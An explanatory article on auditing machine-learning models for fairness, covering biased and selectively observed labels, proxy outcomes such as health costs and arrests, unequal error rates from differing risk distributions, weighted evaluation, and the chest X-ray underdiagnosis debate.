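The laboratory that tested face recognition for the UK police knew who every volunteer was, so it could be sure which matches were correct. Auditors of lending, medical and criminal justice systems usually have to treat existing records as the correct answers. If those records contain more errors for one group, the errors distort that group's results, and collecting more records of the same kind doesn't remove the distortion.

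### How missing cases distort the results

Suppose that two groups of 1,000 people each include 200 who have a certain disease. Doctors have diagnosed all 200 in group A but only 100 in group B. An auditor who treats the diagnoses as the truth tests two models. One flags everyone who is sick, and the other flags exactly the people with a diagnosis. These are the results for group B:

| | Flags everyone who is sick | Reproduces the records |
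|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Measured false positive rate | 100 / 900 = 11% | 0% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 100 / 200 = 50% | 100% |
| Measured true positive rate | 100% | 100% |
| Actual true positive rate | 100% | 50% |

Both models get perfect results in group A. The auditor would conclude that the first model is unfair to group B and that the second has no faults, although the first is always right and the second misses half of group B's cases.

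Demographic parity doesn't depend on recorded outcomes, so it would give a different result. The first model flags 20% of each group, while the second flags 20% of group A and 10% of group B. But the auditor can't tell from the records whether the disease is rarer in group B. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* calls such biases in recorded outcomes "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data".

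Biased labels also make the models trained on them less fair. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in several training sets. This reduced fairness much more than shrinking the group's share of the data did. Changing just 20% of those labels produced a larger gap in true positive rates between groups than leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data altogether.

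### Health costs as a proxy for illness

Sometimes every record is accurate but measures the wrong thing. A proxy label is a recorded outcome that stands in for the one of interest. The best-known case involves an algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for care management programs, which offer extra appointments and dedicated nurses to people with complex health needs. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

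Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their predicted costs were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

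| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm would have passed an audit that used cost as the outcome, because Black and white patients with the same score had roughly the same costs. A check of selection rates would have been even more misleading, because under the four-fifths rule it would have made white patients seem disadvantaged. Black patients made up 11.9% of the data and 17.7% of those automatically identified, so the algorithm selected about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients.

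The team could see the bias only after linking the scores to health records containing diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score. They also cost an average of $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible causes, such as transportation, competing demands from work and children, distrust of the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients.

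The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of illness, because a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 versus 4.9 a year), so the true difference in illness may be larger than the measured one.

The team simulated a correction to estimate the effect on selection. They compared the white patient just above the cutoff with the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the white patient had fewer chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cutoff were equally ill, which raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

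Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute this rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but that was a separate experiment with a smaller effect. For it, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in their label:

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
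|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The effect was smaller partly because the simulated swaps used illnesses that patients turned out to have, whereas a model has to predict them. Changing the label still nearly doubled the Black share.

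The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Having the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a public synthetic version of the hospital's data. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, which was almost exactly right on average (1.35 predicted, 1.36 observed). But it underestimated the number for Black patients by 0.65 more than for white patients. Part of this gap arose because Black patients were more often in a group with hypertension and many earlier conditions, for which the score underestimated illness in both races. Within that group,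 a gap of 0.61 remained.

They also trained new models on cost and on chronic conditions. The racial gap almost disappeared in the model trained on chronic conditions, falling to 0.13. The cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which a check by race alone would miss. The model trained on chronic conditions had no such gap between women and men.

### Outcomes seen only for some people

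The hospital had cost data for every patient, but in many systems an earlier decision determines whether the outcome is recorded. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a court finds out whether defendants return for trial only if a judge releases them. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper, gave this difficulty its name. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have long known a version of it as verification bias, in which only patients whom doctors chose to test have a confirmed diagnosis.

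Lenders often evaluate a new model on past borrowers. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) warns that this can be highly misleading, especially for fairness measures. In this invented example, loan officers used to reject half of the creditworthy applicants in group B:

| Applicants who would repay | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by loan officers | 540 | 300 |
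| New model approves | 513 (95%) | 285 (95%) |
| Rejected by loan officers | 60 | 300 |
| New model approves | 20 (33%) | 100 (33%) |
| True positive rate for all 600 | 89% | 64% |

The auditor has repayment data only for the first two rows, and finds equal opportunity, with a true positive rate of 95% in both groups. The actual gap is 25 points, because the new model also rejects most of the people the officers rejected, and group B has five times as many of them.

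In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering this problem while advising a small-loans company. He could check the model's decisions when it was stricter than the loan officers, but not when it would have approved someone they had rejected. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) point out that the accuracy documentation the EU's AI Act requires could leave out the most important cases for the same reason.

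Police searches raise a similar problem. Suppose 5% of drivers in each of two groups carry something illegal, and police search 2% of one group and 8% of the other at random. For every 10,000 drivers, they will catch 10 in the first group and 40 in the second. A dataset that counts unsearched drivers as innocent makes the second group look four times as likely to offend. The rate among searched drivers would be the correct 5% for both groups, but only because the searches were random. Real officers choose whom to search, and may need stronger grounds for suspicion with one group than the other. *Fair and Effective Policing for Neighborhood Safety* therefore includes the decision to search as a separate variable when predicting crime from stop-and-frisk records.

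### Rearrest and reoffending

Risk scores for defendants are supposed to predict new crimes, but developers train and test them on new arrests. For drug offenses, this probably exaggerates Black defendants' risk. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite surveys suggesting that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so.

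Many researchers regard arrests for violent crime as a better measure, partly because police have less discretion over them. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Every incident involved one victim and one offender, each recorded as either Black or white.

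| Crime | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| All | 56% | 42% |

The gaps are the reverse of the one in drug arrests, and differences between places explain much of them. In Memphis, 89% of simple assault offenders were Black, and 26% of these assaults led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, 57% of the offenders were Black, and 54% of the assaults led to an arrest. Within each area, the arrest rates for Black and white offenders were similar. Police may put less effort into solving less serious crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. The data can't show whether either explanation is right, and they leave out unreported crimes.

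A score that predicts violent rearrest equally well for both races could therefore underestimate Black defendants' risk of committing a violent crime, while a score based on drug arrests could overestimate their risk of committing a drug offense. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending. That may be right, but the size and even the direction of the bias depend on the crime and the place.

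Testing against arrests can also favor a model that is worse at predicting crime. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, since each one was more likely to lead to an arrest. A model that uses the neighborhood will correctly predict more future arrests for that person, but may wrongly predict more future crimes. Leaving out the neighborhood would then improve the model's predictions of crime, even though it would predict arrests less accurately.

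The effect was similar in the synthetic hospital data, where a model trained to predict costs identified more high-need patients, and more Black patients, when it did not use past costs or demographics.

### Ways to check the outcome

The most direct check is an independent measure of the outcome, such as the laboratory results in the hospital study, but it works only if that measure doesn't share the recorded outcome's bias. Comparing several proxies, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, has the same limitation. Costs, doctor visits and diagnoses all depend on access to care, so agreement among them would be weak evidence that any of them measures illness fairly. If they disagree, someone has to decide which is closest to the system's purpose. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to name the proxies and explain why those proxies represent the system's social goal.

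Random checks require fewer assumptions. In the disease example, 100 of the 900 undiagnosed people in group B are sick. If doctors gave an accurate test to 30 of these people, chosen at random, they would find at least one missed case about 97% of the time. Expert review can be slow, though. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* reports that labeling one medical image takes 2 to 15 minutes.

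Random checks can also solve the problem of selective labels, as the IRS's audits of randomly chosen taxpayers do. A lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject and accept the losses. Courts can hardly release defendants at random, but they can randomize the advice that judges receive. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomized whether a judge saw a risk tool's recommendations. The recommendations did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score would have made those decisions worse.

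This design assumes that a recommendation affects what a defendant does only by changing the judge's decision. As D'Amour explains, the trial can measure the difference between judges with and without the tool, but can only put bounds on how well the tool would perform alone. The trial also wouldn't correct for bias in the recorded outcome, such as unequal chances of arrest for the same crime.

Without random checks, an auditor can estimate the missing outcomes from those of similar people whose outcomes are known, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses. The usual assumption, which *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) calls selection on observables, is that approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to repay. It fails if loan officers noticed something they didn't write down.

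An auditor who doesn't want to assume this can calculate the best and worst possible results. Suppose that the loan officers in the earlier example rejected 420 applicants from group A and 680 from group B, including those who would have defaulted, and that the new model would approve 30 of those from group A and 150 of those from group B. The model's true positive rate could be anywhere from 55% to 95% in group A and from 34% to 97% in group B, depending on which of the rejected applicants would have repaid, so the auditor can't tell which group has the higher rate. Liu and colleagues show that when fairness means demographic parity, an auditor can sometimes find a replacement model that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. They haven't yet published an application to real data.

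An auditor can narrow such ranges with a sensitivity analysis, which tests assumptions about how many errors the records contain. In the disease example, suppose the auditor suspects that doctors missed 100 sick people in group B. The first model flagged 100 people without a diagnosis. Its true positive rate is 100% if they are the missed cases and 50% if none of them are. The second model flagged nobody without a diagnosis, so its true positive rate is 50%. The measured results favored the second model, but under this assumption it can't be better than the first at finding sick people.

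The 2020 paper by Fogliato and colleagues provides formulas for such ranges. When they assumed that the true reoffense rate for white defendants in the COMPAS data equaled the recorded rate for Black defendants, most scenarios produced larger racial disparities than the measured ones. The method doesn't estimate how many crimes are missing from the records, so the auditor needs outside evidence, such as surveys, to choose a plausible number.

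One way to find suspicious labels is to train a model on the data and look for labels that differ from its confident predictions. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested this on the task of outlining features in face images. At corruption levels of 0%, 25% and 50% in one group's labels, the estimated error rate for that group was 3.1%, 9.3% and 15.0%, while the other group's stayed around 3%. The signal weakened at 100% corruption, probably because the model had no correct examples from that group to learn from. A small set of labels known to be correct can confirm what this method finds.

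## When unequal performance is not caused by a faulty model

Correcting the labels doesn't remove every gap. Even a model that makes the best use of accurate data can have different error rates for different groups, because a larger share of one group is at high risk. An auditor who finds a gap has to work out whether it comes from the model, from real differences between the groups, or from how people entered the data.

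### Unequal error rates without a mistake

Suppose patients' medical records indicate a disease risk of either 20% or 80%, and these risks are accurate in two groups of 1,000 patients each. A model flags everyone whose risk is at least 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a risk of 80% | 500 | 200 |
| Patients with a risk of 20% | 500 | 800 |
| Sick patients | 500 | 320 |
| Sick patients flagged | 400 | 160 |
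| Healthy patients flagged | 100 | 40 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

Nobody could build a more accurate classifier for either group from the same records. Yet the model flags 80% of sick patients in group A and 50% in group B. To raise group B's true positive rate to 80%, the model would also have to flag 480 of the group's 800 low-risk patients at random. That would raise the group's false positive rate from 6% to 62% and lower its accuracy to 51%.

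The impossibility results imply a conflict here because the base rates differ (50% and 32%), but error rates can differ even when base rates are equal. A group split evenly between risks of 40% and 60% has the same base rate as group A, but a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%. Its records contain less information about who is sick than group A's, and retraining the model on the same records would not add any.

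Economists and statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. The margin is the threshold, and the usual legal and economic question is whether everyone faces the same threshold. Error rates average over people far from the threshold as well as those near it, so they depend on how risk is distributed within each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that differences in error rates reflect these distributions more than the quality of the decisions.

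They illustrate this with the COMPAS data, in which 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offense. A model using all the recorded information ranked people about equally well in both groups (AUC 0.76 and 0.75). With one threshold of 25%, however, the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. Equalizing the rates at the lowest cost required thresholds of about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper gives these two figures the other way around, but it also describes the white threshold as too strict, which fits only this order.)

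Corbett-Davies and Goel then deliberately worsened the predictions for Black defendants by giving low-risk and high-risk people the same average score. The false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants fell to 0.57, barely better than guessing. A shrinking gap in false positive rates can therefore mean that a model has become less informative about one group.

The argument holds only for accurate models. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) measures how far a classifier departs from applying a single risk threshold to everyone. It proves that, for well-behaved data and within a margin, this departure shrinks as accuracy rises, and that an inaccurate classifier must depart from a single threshold to some degree.

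### Four kinds of difference between groups

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, by Stephen Pfohl and colleagues, works out which gaps to expect from the best possible model. The answer depends on how the groups differ:

- Covariate shift means that the groups have different characteristics, but people with the same characteristics have the same risk. One group might include more smokers, with smoking equally dangerous in both. The example above also fits this description.
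- Outcome shift means that the same recorded characteristics go with different risks, because something unrecorded differs. COMPAS scores show a similar problem. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5.
- Label shift means that the outcome is more common in one group but looks the same in both, as when a disease leaves the same marks on everyone's X-rays.
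- Presentation shift means that the outcome is equally common but looks different, as when a disease causes different symptoms in men and women.

Real groups can differ in several of these ways at once. The table shows which fairness criterion the best possible model is sure to meet in each case.

| Difference between groups | Model that doesn't know the group | Model that knows the group |
|---|---|---|
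| Covariate shift | Calibration by group | Calibration by group |
| Outcome shift | Neither | Calibration by group |
| Label shift | Equalized odds | Calibration by group |
| Presentation shift | Neither | Calibration by group |

Only label shift guarantees equalized odds, and the guarantee no longer holds if the model is given the group as an input. Suppose a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, and that half of one group and a tenth of the other are sick. A model that flags every shadow has the same true and false positive rates in both groups. But a patient with a shadow has an 80% chance of disease in the first group and only a 31% chance in the second. A model that is given the group and flags patients whose chance of disease is above 50% would flag nobody in the second group. It would miss every sick patient there, although its accuracy for that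 group would rise from 80% to 90%.

None of the four cases guarantees equal accuracy, or equality on every other measure of average performance.

### Weighted evaluation

Pfohl and colleagues propose testing whether a known difference between groups accounts for a gap. The method has three steps:

1. Choose what to hold constant, such as the features, the true outcome or the model's score.
2. Weight each person in the whole population by the probability that someone with the same value belongs to the group in question. The weighted population then resembles the group.
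3. Compute the performance measure for the weighted population and compare it with the group's own result.

In the first example, the true positive rate is 68% for both groups together and 50% for group B, a gap of 18 points. Group B contains 800 of the 1,300 low-risk patients and 200 of the 700 high-risk ones, so each low-risk patient gets a weight of 0.62 and each high-risk patient a weight of 0.29. The weighted population has a true positive rate of 50%, the same as group B's, so the mix of patients accounts for the whole gap.

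Suppose that 30% of group B's supposedly low-risk patients are sick instead of 20%. The group's true positive rate is 40%, but the weighted population's is 43%. The remaining three-point gap shows that patients with the same records have different risks depending on their group. The gap is small partly because the comparison population includes group B.

An auditor who reweights groups to compare them has to choose the right variable to weight by. Weighting by features accounts for performance gaps under covariate shift. Weighting by the true outcome does the same under label shift, if the model doesn't take group membership as an input. Weighting by score tests whether the same score corresponds to the same risk in every group.

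Pfohl and colleagues tested these predictions by simulating each kind of difference, with 50,000 cases for training and 20,000 for testing. The results generally agreed with the theory. Including each person's group as an input improved the model's predictions in every case except covariate shift. However, if the other features nearly reveal the group, a model behaves as if group were an input, and weighting by features explains the gap whatever its cause. This matters for medical images because neural networks can often predict a patient's race from them.

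They also used California census records, for which nobody knows the true causes of the differences. One task was to predict whether a worker earned more than $50,000, as 50% of white people and 20% of Hispanic people in the data did. Adding race and ethnicity to the model helped only a little, and the other features explained much of the performance gap. The other task was to predict which people with low incomes had public health insurance. Adding race and ethnicity improved these predictions for nearly every group, and the other features generally didn't explain the gaps, so the records probably lacked something relevant to insurance.

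The income model's scores also meant something different for the smallest group, which combined Native Americans, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. Adding race as a feature didn't solve this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suspect the shared model fitted this group poorly because the group was so small.

### What selection bias does to the tests

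All of this assumes that the data represent the people on whom the model will be used. If they don't, the effect depends on how people were selected into the data. If selection depended only on the features or the group, the best model that knows the group remains calibrated in the full population, although its error rates can change. If selection depended only on the outcome, the model's scores don't match the true risks, but people with the same score still have the same risk in every group.

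The worst case occurs when a person's chance of entering the data depends on the outcome together with the group or the features. In one simulation, people with a negative outcome had an 80% chance of entering, while those with a positive outcome had a 50% chance in one group and 25% in the other. Among people with a true risk of 50% who entered the data, 38% had a positive outcome in the first group and 24% in the second. A model could be perfectly calibrated on these records and still give very different scores to people with the same true risk. Comparing the groups or weighting the results would not expose the problem, because both use the same skewed records. The auditor needs outside knowledge of how people entered the data.

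### Where the argument can excuse too much

Weighted evaluation can make a bad model look acceptable. Suppose a symptom is common in one group and rare in the other, and the developers had so few examples of it that the model classifies it as harmless. Everyone with the symptom gets the same wrong prediction, so weighting by symptoms fully explains the gap between the groups. The test shows that the model makes similar predictions for similar people, but those predictions can all be wrong. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

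Weighting by score has the same weakness as any calibration test, which is that a lender can pass it while ignoring applicants' incomes. Grouping scores into broad categories adds another weakness. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that "low", "medium" and "high" risk labels can be calibrated in two groups even though the cutoffs differ. A court that detained everyone labeled "high" would then jail some members of one group while releasing equally risky members of the other.

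A harder objection is that the differences between groups may result from injustice. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination contributes to differences in reoffending, but consider it misleading to call an algorithm unfair for identifying those differences accurately. That is a reasonable judgment about the algorithm, but it doesn't settle whether an institution should act on the predictions in the same way for everyone, or at all. Pfohl and colleagues limit their analysis to cases in which accurate prediction for every group serves fairness, as it might when a hospital offers helpful treatment to everyone at high risk. It is much less obvious that accurate prediction serves fairness when a court uses it to decide whom to jail.

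### The chest X-ray dispute

Researchers have argued over these questions in medical imaging. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on three public datasets and on a combined set of 707,626 images. They studied the label "no finding", which means an X-ray shows no disease. A group's underdiagnosis rate was the share of its images with a recorded disease that the model labeled "no finding".

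With one threshold for everyone, the rate in a large Boston dataset was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often even higher for patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. In data from a research hospital that selects its patients, men and people over 80 had the highest rates, though the over-80 group was small.

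The groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence that the models were selectively underdiagnosing these patients, since random errors would have raised both rates. But in the example at the start of this section, group A also has more false positives and fewer false negatives than group B, even though the model is as good as it can be. Which groups appear worse off also depends on the measure. Among patients whom the models labeled "no finding", the share who were ill was lower for women than for men and lower for younger people than for older ones.

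*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) objects that the study could not separate the effects of a biased model from those of differences in the data. In a dataset from Stanford, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. A single threshold should produce unequal error rates in such data. *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022) raises a related objection.

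Bernhardt and colleagues also pointed to a problem with the labels. If doctors had underdiagnosed some groups, their mistakes would be in both the training and the test data, so a model that copied them could look fairer than one that correctly recognized the disease. We can interpret the gap as underdiagnosis only if the test labels are trustworthy, but the training labels came from the same source, so they would be trustworthy too. This is a strong objection to the idea that the models had learned doctors' bias. It doesn't rule out other faults, such as a poor fit to a small group, and Bernhardt and colleagues did not suggest that the models were fair.

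Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues later published a reply. Their original paper had already argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when disease rates differ, because patients whom a model misses more often are worse off whatever the reason. It also described problems with setting a separate threshold for each group. Small groups provide too little data to set one accurately, the number of thresholds multiplies with every added attribute, and self-reported race can vary.

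*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) tested how much the mix of patients matters. The team, which includes all three of the critics, set a threshold that gave an overall false positive rate of 20% for "no finding". The rate for Black patients was about 23% in the Stanford data and 25% in the Boston data. The team then resampled the test images so that the racial groups had equal sizes and similar ages and disease rates. The gaps between groups disappeared in the Stanford data and nearly disappeared in the Boston data.

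Resampling did not remove the gap for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The models still detected a smaller share of cases among Black patients, and in the Stanford data they also had a lower AUC for this group. The mix of patients therefore seems to explain much of the racial gap for "no finding" but not the gap for pleural effusion. Resampling can't correct wrong labels, which could have affected either result.

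A much larger study, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea that the threshold plays a major role. It tested 117 chest X-ray models covering 13 findings. Within the Boston hospital, 107 models had a significant racial gap in false positive rates, and the median gap across all 117 was 12 points. At Stanford, 54 models had a significant gap, and the median was 6 points. No model had a significant racial gap in AUC within either hospital, but 40 had one when the team pooled data from different hospitals, much as pooling can create an apparent disparity in Simpson's paradox.

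The null result for AUC does not rule out a real difference, because a difference in the Boston data typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant. The mix of patients does not explain all the gaps either. When the team compared patients within the same hospital, age band and X-ray view, 88 models still had a significant gap in false positive rates. These false positives are false alarms about a particular disease, whereas Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues were concerned with missed disease. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant racial gap in true positive rates within either hospital, but those rates usually depend on fewer images, which makes a gap harder to detect.

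They recommend examining a model's thresholds before retraining it. Changing them need not mean setting a different threshold for each race. They cite work by Lotter, who reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting separate thresholds for different X-ray views.

Adjusting thresholds would do less to reduce gaps between age groups. Within hospitals, 64 of the 117 models had significant differences in AUC between age groups, which no threshold can remove. Newer kinds of model also have age gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a difference of about 20 percentage points in underdiagnosis rates between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

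### How to tell the explanations apart

An auditor can check for the main explanations in this order:

1. Biased sampling. Find out how people entered the data, and compare the group's size, characteristics and outcome rate with an outside source or a random sample of people who were left out. If entry depended on both the outcome and the group, the later steps can mislead unless the auditor can estimate how strongly.

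2. Poor fit. Check calibration in each group, then train a more flexible model on the same features, with more of the group's records if possible. If the group's results improve on new cases, the original model was not making good use of the information it had. This check should come before any weighting, which can hide a poor fit.

3. Missing information. Add group membership to the model as an experiment, even if the final model won't use it. If predictions improve, the same features probably mean different things in different groups. Also compare the groups' AUCs. If even the best available model ranks one group's cases less accurately, the features may be less informative about that group, and the remedy is to measure something new.

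4. Different case mix. Weight the results by the features, or by the true outcome if the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes marks on an X-ray. If the gap disappears and the earlier checks found nothing, the mix of cases is the likeliest explanation. Retraining probably won't help, but somebody still has to decide whether the threshold places too much of the harm on one group.

A gap can have more than one cause, and the checks don't always give a clear answer. For pleural effusion in Black patients, a gap remained after resampling, which suggests that age and disease rates don't fully explain it, though the groups could still differ in disease severity. The lower AUC at Stanford is consistent with poor fit, missing information or wrong labels. Radiologists could test the labels by relabeling a random sample of the images, and developers could train on more X-rays of Black patients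 to see whether the model improves.
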